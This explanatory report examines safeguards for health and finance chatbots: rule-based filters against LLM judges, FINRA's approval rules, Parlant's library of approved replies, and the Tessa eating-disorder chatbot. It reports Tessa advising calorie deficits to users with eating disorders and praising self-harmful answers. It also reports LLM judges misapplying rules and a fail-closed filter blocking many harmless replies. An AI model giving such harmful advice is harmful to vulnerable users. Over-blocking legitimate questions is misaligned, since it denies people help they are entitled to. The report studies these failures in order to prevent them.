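The usual alternative is an LLM judge, a language model asked to decide whether another model's answer breaks a rule. Lyu and colleagues compared the two methods on 294 conversations from the dataset behind *Between Help and Harm* (2025), a study of how chatbots handle mental-health crises. Llama 3.3 70B extracted the facts for the filter and, separately, judged each reply against the full text of the rules.

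The two methods reached the same outcome in only 104 conversations (35%).

| | Facts and rules | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Demanded a crisis resource from a reply that already had 988 or 911 | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| False crisis alarms | 39 of 81 (48.1%) | 23 of 81 (28.4%) |
| Missed violations of the crisis rule | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Blocked replies to messages sampled as harmless | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

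The judge made its 55 wrong demands because it failed to apply the rule, even though it could recognise the phone number. When the researchers asked the same model only whether the reply contained a recognised crisis resource, it answered yes in 54 of those 55 cases. Letting the judge explain its reasoning barely helped. The filter can't make this mistake because it searches for the digits. The comparison is slightly unfair because the judge did not receive the result of that search. But cancelling the judge's wrong demands and applying the filter's order of priority to its answers raised agreement only to 41.5%.

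The filter was worse at identifying who was in crisis. It never flags a missing crisis number when one is present, so all 39 of its false alarms must involve messages for which the clinicians' labels did not call for a crisis resource. The fail-closed default can't explain most of them, since treating uncertain facts as harmless would have changed only two of the 294 outcomes. The model must have given definite but wrong answers, or the rules must be broader than the clinicians' judgement of individual cases.

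Neither method was clearly safer. There were only 13 violations, so missing 2 of them is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 4% to 42%. The clinicians also disagreed about many of the messages, and the researchers used the more experienced clinician's label for 52 of the 94 labelled ones.

The judge also reported 106 violations of the non-reinforcement rule. The researchers checked 20 of them, and in 19 the reply contained neither a numeric target nor an affirmation. The other was a real violation that the filter missed because the model wrongly answered that the reply gave no numeric target.

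### Narrower questions for LLM judges

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of research on these judges, concludes that they "do not reliably execute rubrics as formal decision rules". The 55 wrong demands are consistent with that conclusion, but judges can do much better when the question is narrow.

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) asked LLM judges one yes-or-no question at a time about 64 replies to simulated users with psychosis. The best judge's agreement with human raters was 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the two raters, who had no clinical training, was 0.80. The best judge agreed perfectly with the raters on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but a panel of three judges reached only 0.34 on whether it embellished a delusion.

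Asking one narrow question at a time is close to fact extraction, so some of the judge's trouble with the mental-health rules may have come from applying all four at once. Lyu and colleagues did not test this effect separately.

Rules and LLM judges also catch different errors. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted one error in each of 416 records of AI agents working in a simulated health-record system.

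| Planted error | Caught by rules | Caught by a majority of six judges |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required laboratory check (38) | 100% | 95% |
| Used the wrong test, drug or referral code (60) | 0% | 100% |
| Misreported a clinical value (60) | 70% | 35% |
| All eight types (416) | 71% | 87% |

Together they caught 97%. Every correct record had to pass the rule checker to enter the test, so the study can't show how often the rules would raise false alarms. The judges do raise false alarms. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of records contained an error, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct.

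The judges needed the health records to work well. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and could not tell these from the faulty ones. In nine of 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge's explanation stated that a reported value contradicted the record, but the judge still did not flag the error.

### What the fail-closed default costs

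There is good reason to make such a filter fail-closed. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, used a similar method to label training data, and the model's output was unreadable for eight of 200 prompts, all of them harmful prompts about self-harm. A filter that let them through would have failed on some of the most dangerous messages.

To measure how often their filter blocks acceptable replies, Lyu and colleagues ran it on replies to 500 borderline health prompts that they had not used in developing the rules. The prompts came from *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built to measure over-refusal. An LLM rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones that still looked suspicious, and the researchers kept those that at least four of seven filter models classified as harmless. Some of the kept prompts may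 therefore be less harmless than intended, and some blocks may be justified. Chatbots' own refusal rates also vary widely. On the benchmark's 1,000 hardest prompts, GPT-5 refused 66.8% and Qwen-Plus 0.1%, although Zhang and colleagues chose those prompts because at least ten of the 30 models they tested had refused them.

The mental-health filter at first blocked 30 of the 500 replies (6.0%). The team then revised the rules and reworded the questions that the model answers. One change narrowed the definition of acute distress, which should have led the filter to flag fewer crises, but the number of blocked replies rose to 80 (16.0%).

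Because the filter stores its facts separately from its rules, the researchers could combine the old and new versions of each to find the cause.

| Replies blocked, out of 500 | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Old facts** | 30 | About 30 (one outcome changed) |
| **New facts** | 74 | 80 |

The new facts account for 44 of the 50 extra blocks and the new rules for six. The narrower definition lowered the model's confidence about acute distress. For 56 prompts, its answers were in the wrong format, and acute distress was still undetermined after the software repaired them. The fail-closed default treated these cases as crises, so the filter blocked all 56 replies.

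Only 56 other replies passed unchanged. The remaining 364 received an added referral, in 359 cases because the model could not grade the user's distress or how far it interfered with daily life. Many health questions include no information about either. The instructions did not specify whether the model should treat missing information as "none" or "undetermined", so clearer instructions might remove many of these referrals, but nobody has tested this.

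If the filter had treated undetermined facts as harmless, it would have passed 471 replies and blocked 24. Sending every uncertain case to a person would have required human review of 431 of the 500. The clinicians kept the cautious default after seeing the measured drawbacks, although there is no evidence that it catches crises the alternatives would miss. Lyu and colleagues say the filter is not ready for public use.

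Amazon's service marks a result as ambiguous and gives no verdict when the model's confidence in its translation is too low, according to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks* recommends asking the user to clarify in that case. An assistant that can't tell whether someone is in danger could also ask, which would be less disruptive than replacing its answer to a question about sleep.

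### The design in *Preventing Another Tessa*

In *Preventing Another Tessa*, a response to the Tessa chatbot's weight-loss advice, Reddy and Reddy (2025) propose a simpler combination of fixed checks and a language model. A keyword check first blocks messages about subjects such as calorie targets. The model then writes its answer and, in the same call, a verdict on whether that answer is safe. Software discards the answer if the verdict is "unsafe" or unreadable. Finally, software scans the text for forbidden words and numbers.

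They tested several designs on 50 unsafe prompts, all with the same small model, Gemma 2 2B.

| Design | Unsafe prompts blocked | Processing time compared with no safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 2 of 50 | 1.0 |
| Strict system instructions | 11 of 50 | 1.0 |
| Keyword check on the message | 26 of 50 | 1.0 |
| LLM judge on the draft | 50 of 50 | 1.2 |
| Answer and verdict in one call | 50 of 50 | 1.2 |

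The low score for keywords is believable, because people can ask for diet advice without using any obvious word. The perfect scores are weaker evidence, because a filter that catches 95% of unsafe prompts would still score 50 out of 50 about one time in 13. The test also included 50 safe prompts, but Reddy and Reddy do not report how many each design flagged, so the false-alarm rates are unknown. They also did not test the complete combination they recommend.

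Their verdict includes a list of violations, such as "calorie targets". Staff can see from the list what kind of rule the model judged the answer to have broken, but not which facts led to that judgment. The same model also writes both the answer and the verdict, and may recommend a weekly weigh-in and then approve it. The clinicians' filter can use a different model to extract the facts, and fixed rules make the decision. It was slower, taking about 14 seconds per conversation, compared with 4 for the LLM judge.

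### What staff can trace

Written rules did not make the mental-health filter more stable. When the researchers let the model's answers vary at random, the filter's outcome changed in 37 of the 294 conversations and the judge's outcome changed in 30. The researchers could trace all 37 of the filter's changes to particular facts, but none of the judge's 30.

That makes errors easier to repair. If the model gets a fact wrong, engineers can reword the question or change the model. If the facts are right but the outcome is not what the clinicians intended, the rule needs changing. While labelling test messages, for example, the clinicians disagreed about whether self-injury without suicidal intent called for a crisis number. One of them settled the question in writing. The team then added the self-harm condition to the crisis rule, whereas a classifier would have needed new labels and retraining.

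The record shows which facts produced a decision, but not whether those facts are true. If the model misses a dose, the medication rule will always pass the reply, and the record will show no sign of the mistake. Someone has to compare the recorded facts with the conversation to find it, and no study has yet tested whether these records help an independent reviewer do that.

A reply can also pass all four rules and still be unsafe. It could urge a frightened user to go home and confront a violent partner, as long as it suggested a therapist and included 988. The filter checks one message and one reply at a time, so it can miss a danger that becomes clear only over several messages.

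## Approved replies: who approves them and how a system chooses one

A responsible person checks the wording of an approved reply before any customer asks the question, whereas a filter checks an answer after the model has written it.

The main attraction of approved replies is that one review covers every later use. A compliance officer might spend half an hour on a reply about refunds, and the assistant can then send it 10,000 times. Reviewing 10,000 newly written answers at three minutes each would take 500 hours. Customers who ask the same thing also get the same answer, and the organisation can show who agreed to the wording and when. That record would help a company accused, as Air Canada was, of failing to take reasonable care.

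Approval is only reliable if the approver knows the subject. A reply about warfarin needs approval from a clinician or pharmacist, and one about pension tax needs approval from someone who knows the tax rules. Most organisations choose their own approvers, but American stockbroking firms must follow a rule that specifies who approves which text.

### Rule 2210 and the 25-customer limit

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body, writes and enforces rules for US broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers. Its Rule 2210 governs what these firms write to the public. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) explains the current rule and proposes changes to it.

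A written message that goes to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days is a retail communication. An "appropriately qualified registered principal", meaning a manager registered with FINRA to supervise that kind of business, generally has to approve it before the firm uses it. A message that goes to 25 or fewer retail customers in that time is correspondence, which the firm can supervise more flexibly, for example by reading a sample after staff have sent it. Firms also have flexibility in supervising messages that go only to institutional investors.

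The main retail communications that do not need approval in advance are posts in an interactive online forum, such as a live discussion on social media, and messages that neither make a financial or investment recommendation nor promote the firm's products or services. The firm may supervise both kinds as it does correspondence.

Under FINRA's guidance, a chatbot's messages can fall into any of the rule's categories. These invented cases show how the limit would apply to a broker's assistant.

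| Message | Retail customers receiving it in 30 days | Must a principal approve it first? |
|---|---|---|
| A standard reply recommending the firm's own index fund | 400 | Yes |
| The same recommendation, newly written by an LLM for one customer | 1 | No, because it is correspondence |
| A standard reply explaining how to reset a password | 400 | No, because it recommends and promotes nothing |

The standard recommendation needs approval even though it is the easiest text to check, but a customer can receive the LLM's version before anyone has read it. This difference in treatment made more sense when a trained broker wrote every individual letter.

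An LLM could also send 400 customers 400 slightly different versions of the same recommendation. Each message counts as correspondence on its own, but together they look very much like a retail communication. FINRA accepts that the approval requirement is hard to apply to AI-generated text, partly because which standard applies depends on how widely the firm distributes a message and whether the message recommends or promotes anything. A firm can't be sure of either before the model has written the message.

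Messages in every category must be fair and balanced and must not be false, exaggerated or misleading. The firm is responsible for a message whether a person or an AI system wrote it. If a retail communication recommends a security, the firm also needs a reasonable basis for the recommendation and must disclose certain facts, such as whether the person who prepared the communication has a financial interest in the security.

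### How often approved text still breaks the rules

FINRA's records give some idea of how reliable a principal's approval is. Firms must file certain retail communications with FINRA, and a principal must approve each one before the firm files it. FINRA's staff then review it and tell the firm whether it meets the standards. The figures below cover required filings from 2023 to 2025.

| | Filings | Noncompliant |
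|---|---|---|
| Filed after first use | 172,898 | 10% |
| Filed before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
| First-year filings by new firms (included in the row above) | 1,295 | 69% |

About one in ten texts filed with FINRA broke a rule, even though a qualified person should already have approved them. FINRA counts technical faults as well as substantive ones, so fewer than one in ten would have misled anybody. The filings cover fund advertising and other retail material, not chatbot replies in particular.

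New firms produced 889 of the roughly 1,080 noncompliant texts filed before first use. New firms have to file everything they distribute widely, while established firms mostly file material about particular products, so their noncompliance rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, the new firms' rate of 69% suggests that approval is weak protection when the approver is new to the rules. An organisation launching its first library of approved replies is in a similar position.

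### The proposal to end universal approval in advance

FINRA proposed in Notice 26-14, published on 9 July 2026, to let each firm decide which kinds of retail communication a principal must approve before use. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called the proposal one of the most significant efforts in over a decade to modernise the supervision of broker-dealer communications.

A firm would set out its choices in written procedures. If it did not review everything in advance, it would have to train its staff in the procedures, monitor what they sent, follow up on problems, and keep evidence that it had done so. A firm could continue to approve everything in advance. A principal would still have to review research reports for retail investors before use.

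FINRA gives several reasons for the change. It says the line has blurred between static social media content, which needs approval under the current rule, and interactive content, which doesn't. AI systems can produce too much text too quickly for a principal to read each item. Firms also want to use AI to review communications, which fits badly with a rule that a person must approve each one. The Financial Services Institute, a trade group, had already urged FINRA in June 2025 to take a risk-based approach to advertising reviews, according to ThinkAdvisor's *BDs Demand a Revamp of These FINRA Rules* (2025).

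The proposal lists eight factors for firms to consider, and firms may add others:

1. how complex the product or service is, and how well the firm or its representative knows it;
2. the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the communication, including people paid to contribute or endorse it;
3. whether it makes a recommendation or promotes the firm's products or services;
4. whether it promotes something offered by an affiliate or another third party;
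5. whether it appears to be tailored to a specific audience or individual;
6. whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons;
7. the medium and the method of distribution;
8. any history of problems with the product, service or method.

For a chatbot, these factors would largely remove the anomaly at the 25-customer limit. Recommending the firm's own fund would be a higher risk under the third factor whether the recommendation went to one customer or 400. The fifth factor would count against a newly written answer to a customer's question about their own savings. A principal can't approve such an answer in advance, because it doesn't exist until the customer asks. If the firm judged it too risky to send without review, it would have to use an approved reply or have someone read the draft during the conversation.

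The second factor is awkward to apply when the preparer is a model. FINRA suggests that firms could consider the qualifications of the people who supervise, validate or review the AI tool.

FINRA also asks for views on factual messages that software generates automatically, such as account balances, margin notices and order updates. These resemble approved replies with blanks for data. FINRA asks what difficulties firms have in supervising these messages and keeping records of them, but has not proposed a separate rule for them.

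FINRA acknowledges in the notice that firms may oversee some communications less closely, but it expects no material loss of investor protection because the content standards would stay the same. That expectation can't be tested, because the filing data show how often text approved by a principal breaks the rules, but there is no matching figure for text sent without approval.

### Comments on the proposal

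Comments closed on 11 September 2026. Several individuals and industry bodies supported the change, though some wanted FINRA to say much more about how it would work. The American Securities Association, a trade group, applauded the proposal in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* draws on Mannello's experience of reviewing communications and argues that the current rule often requires the same level of review for different kinds of message. ICFDT, which issues professional credentials, also supported ending mandatory approval. It commented mainly on the factor about the preparer's qualifications and disclosed that it would benefit from a rule that gives weight to credentials.

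The most radical suggestion came from Gupta (2026), a data scientist who works on financial models, in *Regulatory Notice 26-14, Proposed Changes to Modernize Rule 2210*. Gupta argues that firms should supervise the system that generates the messages, because when a model drafts 10,000 communications, "reviewing any one of them is theater". Gupta would require firms to test the system before use against the kinds of claim that Rule 2210 forbids, and then monitor what it writes. A person would review high-risk messages, and a team independent of the business using the system would assess the system itself.

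This is a good argument about newly generated text, where approving one answer reveals little about the next. It applies much less to approved replies, because the reviewer reads the exact words customers will receive. But the firm still has to test whether the system picks the right reply, and a principal can't judge that by reading replies one at a time.

*Matt Collins Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* asks how FINRA would judge a firm that reviewed only a sample of its communications, and requests guidance on text developed from approved templates or content libraries. For example, a principal might approve a template about retirement accounts, and a representative or an LLM might then add two sentences for a particular customer. The notice does not explain whether the firm could treat the result as lower-risk because most of it had been approved.

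In *Jaime Arroyave Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Arroyave strongly supported the change but thought the proposal gave too little guidance on governing the technology. Arroyave's first, practical concern was that a firm must capture each communication to supervise it, because it can't review a message it never recorded.

State regulators have been more wary of AI. NASAA, the association of state and provincial securities regulators in North America, filed a letter on the proposal on the day comments closed. In an earlier letter about a previous FINRA notice, NASAA (2025) warned that AI systems can hallucinate, and that firms could cause "significant unintended consequences" if they do not fully understand, vet and test new technologies.

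The strongest reason to keep approval in advance is that a customer may act on a message before a later review takes place. A related part of FINRA's notice would let firms file certain fund performance comparisons after first use instead of before. FINRA acknowledges that investors might act on false or misleading information before anyone corrects it, but considers the risk low because only about 13% of those filings were noncompliant and its reviews have become faster. Reviews of material filed after first use took an average of 15 business days in 2025, which is far too late for a customer deciding whether to sell an investment that afternoon.

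News coverage up to early December 2026 reported no further step on the proposal, and firms still need a principal's approval under the existing rule. In October, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has to approve FINRA's rule changes, approved a different amendment to Rule 2210. It lets firms show projected performance or target returns to suitable audiences under certain conditions (Almazora, 2026, *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*). FINRA first suggested this in February 2017. The change will make little difference to a chatbot open to everyone, because the amendment generally does not permit projections in messages to a mass audience.

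### Standard response letters in pharmaceuticals

Drug companies have long used approved replies. Doctors and patients write to them about side effects, storage and sometimes uses of a drug that regulators have not approved. A careless answer about an unapproved use could amount to illegal promotion. Medical information departments therefore keep standard response letters that answer common questions using published evidence. Scientifically trained staff write the letters, and medical, legal and regulatory specialists typically review them. The department updates the letters as new studies appear.

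The US Food and Drug Administration's 2011 draft guidance separates private answers from public ones even more sharply than FINRA does. If someone asks about an unapproved use without prompting from the company, the guidance recommends that the company send the information only to that person. If the question appears on a public forum, the company should reply with contact details for its medical staff and leave out the information. The guidance also recommends that the answer address the specific question and come from medical or scientific staff independent of sales and marketing.

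A department that follows this guidance has someone read each enquiry and decide whether a standard letter answers it. In an AI advisory system, software usually makes that decision in a second or two.

### Choosing a reply from the library

Parlant is a software framework for building customer-facing assistants. Its *Canned Responses* documentation describes a library of prewritten replies and four steps for selecting one, using the example of a shop customer who asks whether an item is in stock.

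1. The model drafts an answer in its own words, using the conversation, its instructions and any data it has looked up. In this case it writes that the item is in stock and offers help finding it. The customer doesn't see the draft.
2. The software searches the library for the replies most relevant to the draft. These candidates might include one confirming that the item is available and another apologising that it has just sold out.
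3. The software fills any blanks in the candidates with data, such as the customer's name.
4. The model compares the candidates with the draft and selects the best fit: "Yep, we have it. Should I add it to your cart?"

The system needs a draft, even though nobody will receive it, because the customer's question alone is not enough to choose an approved reply. For example, "We have it" and "we've sold out" are equally relevant to a question about stock. The draft reflects what the stock system reported, so it shows which reply is right.

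The drawback is that the system chooses an approved reply by comparing the library with a draft that nobody has approved. If the draft is wrong, the closest reply in the library may be wrong for the same reason. Parlant tells developers to inspect the drafts and adjust the assistant's instructions until the drafts resemble the replies they want.

Developers can also influence the search by giving a reply "signals", sample drafts that should lead to it. Signals help when the reply contains blanks or is worded differently from anything the model is likely to write. Developers can also tie a reply to a guideline, Parlant's term for an instruction with a condition, such as "the customer asks about refunds". Depending on the setting, the software either considers the reply only when the condition applies, or always considers it and gives it priority when the condition applies.

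Parlant's command for adding a reply to the library needs only the text, so a reply can be added without anyone having approved it, even though Parlant describes the replies as "pre-approved". A bank would need its own control over who can add or edit replies. Otherwise, a developer could change approved wording without the compliance team knowing.

### Data fields that rule a reply out

A blank in a reply, called a field, can also prevent some false statements. Suppose a bank's reply reads, "Your payment has gone through. Your reference is {{successful_transaction.id}}." The payment system supplies the reference only if the payment succeeds. When the reference is missing, Parlant never selects the reply, even if it closely matches a draft in which the model wrongly says that the payment went through.

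The check doesn't cover replies without a field. If the library contains "Your payment has gone through", the system could send it after a failed payment. Writers should therefore include a field in any reply that reports a completed action or a fact about the customer's account. The data also have to be right, since the system can fill in a field correctly from its records and still show yesterday's balance.

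In another type, the generative field, the model writes the value based on the field's name and the conversation. In Parlant's example, the reply asks why the customer wants to return an item, and the model fills in the item's name. That is harmless, but a generative field in the sentence "You should take {{generative.dose}}" could let the model choose a dose inside an approved reply. An organisation could ban generative fields in high-risk replies.

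### Strict, composited and fluid modes

Parlant can restrict the assistant to its library or let it write freely when the library falls short.

| Mode | What the customer receives | When no reply fits |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | Only a reply from the library | The no-match reply |
| **Composited** | The model's draft, rewritten in the style of the closest replies | The customer still gets text written by the model |
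| **Fluid** | A reply from the library if there is a good match | The model's own answer |

Parlant recommends that organisations worried about high-risk uses start with strict mode, the only one of the three modes that keeps to approved wording. Composited mode copies the bank's tone of voice but can still give bad advice.

Parlant's documents describe the modes inconsistently. *Message Generation* describes composited mode as a mixture of fixed fragments and newly written text, and assigns style imitation to a fourth mode, canned-fluid. Its description of fluid mode doesn't mention the library. Under either description of composited mode, customers receive sentences that nobody approved. An organisation should check how its installed version behaves before relying on a mode's name.

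Developers can change the mode during a conversation. An assistant might normally run in fluid mode but switch to strict when the customer mentions a pension. If several settings are in force at once, the most restrictive one applies. Switching modes is a practical way to follow Stanley and Lettie's suggestion of keeping approved replies for high-stakes questions, but it works only if the system recognises the subject. If the system doesn't recognise that "my retirement pot" means a pension, it stays in fluid mode and the model answers freely.

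The organisation can write the no-match reply itself, and should do so carefully because the reply may go to people with urgent or unusual problems. "Sorry, I didn't understand" would mislead a customer whose question was clear. "I don't have an approved answer to that. You can speak to our pensions team on this number" is accurate and tells the customer where to get help.

Parlant's vendor claims that restricting an assistant to a set of approved replies means "completely eliminating the risk of even subtle unwanted or hallucinated outputs". That claim is too strong. Strict mode with fixed text stops the model from inventing a sentence, but the system can still send a true sentence that answers the wrong question. Some of Parlant's options also let in new text. Besides generative fields, a connected tool can return a complete answer as a candidate reply, and developers can replace the fixed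 no-match reply with one composed during the conversation. The model also normally writes the short acknowledgements that an assistant sends while it works, such as "Got it", unless developers supply their own. Such an acknowledgement could sound like approval if a user has just said they are about to transfer their savings to a man who phoned them.

### A pension and a card debt

Suppose a British bank's customer writes, without logging in, "I'm 58 and owe £9,000 on my credit card. Should I cash in my pension to clear it?" The model drafts, "At 58 you can take money from your pension, and a quarter is usually tax-free. Clearing your card would save a lot of interest, so it could be a good move."

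The draft is individualised advice. It leaves out the income tax that may be due on the rest of the money, the loss of retirement income, and other ways of dealing with the debt. The software finds four candidate replies in the bank's library.

| Candidate reply | How well it answers this customer |
|---|---|
| "Paying off your card early reduces the interest you pay. Would you like to make a payment?" | It is true, but after this question it sounds like a yes. |
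| "Your card balance is {{card_balance}}. Your next payment is due on {{due_date}}." | The system can't select it, because the customer has not logged in and the data are missing. |
| "You can usually take money from a pension from age 55. Up to a quarter is normally tax-free, and the rest counts as income." | It explains whether the customer can withdraw the money, not whether to do so. |
| "I can't tell you whether to use your pension to pay a debt. Taking money out could mean a tax bill and less to live on later. Pension Wise offers free guidance on pensions, and StepChange offers free debt advice. Please speak to them before you decide." | It is the reply that the bank's compliance team wrote for this question. |

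All four texts could pass a careful review, because none contains a false statement. The bank wants the system to send the last one. But the model chooses by comparing the candidates with its draft, which supports clearing the card, so the closest match is probably the offer to take a card payment.

The bank can prevent this in several ways. It can instruct the model never to recommend for or against a pension withdrawal, so that it drafts a refusal to advise. It can tie the card-payment reply to a guideline that applies only when a customer asks how to make a payment, which removes that reply from the candidates here. It can also give the debt-and-pension reply a signal that resembles the bad draft, such as "using your pension to clear your card could save you interest". The search would then find the safe reply even when the model drafts the wrong answer.

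With these settings, strict mode should send the debt-and-pension reply word for word. Composited mode would start from the model's draft, so if that draft still favoured the withdrawal, the customer could receive that advice in the bank's house style. The modes differ most if the compliance team never wrote a reply for this question. Strict mode should then send the no-match reply, provided the system rejects the other candidates as poor matches. Fluid mode would send the draft, and the customer would read that cashing in a pension could be a good move.

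### Measuring whether the system picks the right reply

Parlant's account of its selection method gives no figures for how often the system chooses correctly. *Message Generation* reports success rates, but they measure how well a model follows instructions when it writes a message. On Parlant's own tests, the success rate was 81.5% for a model that answered directly, 86.1% for one that reasoned first, and 90.2% for one that used Parlant's preferred method, which makes the model restate each instruction, and how it will follow it, immediately before writing.

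Those results are only indirect evidence of how well a system selects approved replies. If the model fails to follow an instruction in roughly one test in ten even with the vendor's best method, a bank should expect some drafts to break a rule against pension advice. The library of approved replies affects how many of those drafts would lead to the wrong one.

The model that sorts messages in Dhavalikar and Vijayan's banking assistant scored very well, but it only had 19 types to choose from. Choosing among hundreds of replies, some of which differ only in a condition or an exception, is harder.

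A bank would have to measure coverage and selection accuracy on its own customers' questions. Coverage is the share of questions for which the library contains a suitable reply. Selection accuracy is how often the system chooses a suitable reply, or the no-match reply when the library has nothing suitable. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 questions in strict mode and get these results.

| | Right approved reply | Wrong approved reply | No-match reply |
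|---|---|---|---|
| **Library has a suitable reply (850)** | 800 | 20 | 30 |
| **Library has none (150)** | – | 45 | 105 |

The library covers 850 of the 1,000 questions (85%), and the system makes the right choice for 905 of the 1,000. It sends a wrong approved reply 65 times, 45 of them in response to the 150 questions that the library doesn't cover. A test that used only questions with a known approved answer would detect 20 wrong replies in 850 and miss the other 45.

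## How approved replies fail

A sensible approved reply can still do harm, because its approver could not know what message it would answer. The best evidence comes from Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. Researchers wrote its replies in advance, then read thousands of real conversations to see how well the replies worked.

### Fixed praise for self-hatred

The chatbot Tessa delivered Body Positive, a programme for women aged 18 to 30 at risk of developing an eating disorder. An earlier online version had worked better when a human moderator encouraged the users, but moderators were too expensive to provide for large numbers of people. Researchers at Stanford, Washington University in St. Louis and elsewhere therefore turned the material into an introduction and eight scripted conversations. X2AI, later renamed Cass, ran them on its chatbot platform.

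*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports on 2,409 people who used the chatbot Tessa between September 2019 and May 2020 and sent it 52,129 comments. Tessa often asked an open question and then sent a fixed, encouraging reply, which went badly wrong when users gave an answer the chatbot's writers had not expected.

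| What Tessa asked for | What a user wrote | Part of the fixed reply |
|---|---|---|
| Things that made the user feel good about themselves | That they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements | "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" |
| A time when the user felt best about their body | "When I was underweight and could see my bones" | "let's keep working on making you feel this good more often" |
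| A small goal for healthy eating | "Don't eat" | "pat yourself on the back for doing this hard work" |

A reviewer reading only the right-hand column would have little reason to object. Praise is riskier than information in a fixed reply because it endorses whatever the user has just written, whereas a fact about eating disorders is true regardless of the user's message.

### The repairs and what they cost

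The researchers replaced most of the general praise with more neutral replies. After the question about eating goals, for example, Tessa now thanked users for taking the time to think about it. The researchers also used the platform's AI to classify each comment's tone as positive, negative or unsure, so that a self-critical answer could get a different reply. In one new reply, Tessa acknowledged that people sometimes find it hard to remember their good qualities and suggested thinking of something a close acquaintance would say.

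Neutral wording stopped Tessa from praising a user who planned not to eat, but Tessa still did not respond to the plan, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

Seven reviewers read the transcripts every month from December 2019 to May 2020. Each had 4,000 to 5,000 lines a month, which took up to two hours. The reading took no more than 60 hours in total. The team also held eight one-hour meetings, which took 56 working hours if all seven reviewers attended every one, and spent further time making the changes.

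The review took little time for a service with more than 2,000 users, but reviewers had to read over 150,000 lines at less than a second and a half each. They could skim much of the text because it was Tessa's repeated script, but they could still easily have missed a worrying remark.

From 10 March 2020, after many of the changes, the team reviewed another 26,305 lines of user comments, about half of the total. The results were encouraging: they found only a few minor errors, none of which had spoiled a user's experience. But the researchers were judging their own changes, and they had no scoring guide or measure of how much reviewers agreed. They also published no error rate for the earlier months, so nobody can calculate how much the replies improved.

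In January 2020 the team added a reminder for users who had not entered an ID number, which stopped the opt-out function from working properly. One user typed "STOP", confirmed that they wanted no more messages, and then received another question about the study. Chan and colleagues recommend regular transcript reviews even after a chatbot is finished, because any later change can introduce a fault.

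### Tessa's weight-loss advice

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), the largest American charity in its field, put Tessa on its website in February 2022, after a clinical trial with promising results. Cass ran the service for free. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said in WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) that later in 2022 the company gave Tessa an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI to write new replies.

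In May 2023 many people tried Tessa after hearing that NEDA was closing its helpline and promoting the chatbot. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon told her to lose one to two pounds a week and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, told Tessa that she had an eating disorder and hated her body. It still recommended a "safe daily calorie deficit", according to The New York Times' *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its ‘Harmful’ Focus on Weight Loss* (2023).

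NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May 2023, less than a day after Maxwell sent the organisation screenshots. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) reports no known public use of Tessa since then.

Doctors told the press that the advice, which included a calorie deficit, could be generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health. So a filter that checked only the reply could have passed it. The advice also came with a recommendation to consult a healthcare provider, but that did not make a calorie deficit suitable for someone with an eating disorder.

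According to Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, Cass found unhealthy advice in about 25 of the 25,000 messages exchanged over that holiday weekend (The Wall Street Journal, *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders*, 2023). That is 0.1%, but the total includes messages unrelated to dieting. The rate was probably much higher for people who asked about losing weight, since several people who tested the chatbot after Maxwell got similar advice.

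Thompson also said 5,200 people had used Tessa before that weekend without complaints. But WYSU reports that in October 2022 NEDA passed on screenshots from Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder charity. The screenshots showed Tessa telling her to choose "healthy" snacks, such as fruit, over a bag of chips. Rauws said this text was prewritten and unrelated to generative AI. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead Tessa's design, said her team had not written it. If both are right, somebody added a fixed reply that the clinicians had never approved.

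### Whether NEDA authorised the change

NEDA at first denied that Tessa could have given the advice. Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong* reports that NEDA's head of communications had said Tessa "can't go off script", and that she called Maxwell's complaint "a flat out lie" but apologised briefly after seeing the screenshots. NEDA then told Cheddar News that someone had hacked Tessa, and that its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". In HuffPost's *The National Eating Disorders Association Disabled Its Chatbot* (2023), Rauws also mentioned "bad actors trying to trick Tessa", but thanked others for testing the chatbot out of concern.

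Maxwell and Conason described asking the kind of ordinary questions that NEDA's visitors could be expected to ask, so an attack is a poor explanation for the advice that caused the scandal.

Rauws later confirmed in The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) that Cass had added an AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa, in 2022. He said the company had kept to its contract with NEDA. Thompson replied that nobody had consulted NEDA about the change and that NEDA had not authorised it. NEDA believed Tessa was still running on the original closed system.

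These accounts may be compatible. If the contract let Cass upgrade its software without announcing each upgrade, Cass would have had permission to change the system even though nobody at NEDA had decided that a language model should answer questions about food. The press reports do not quote the contract, so they can't settle the matter.

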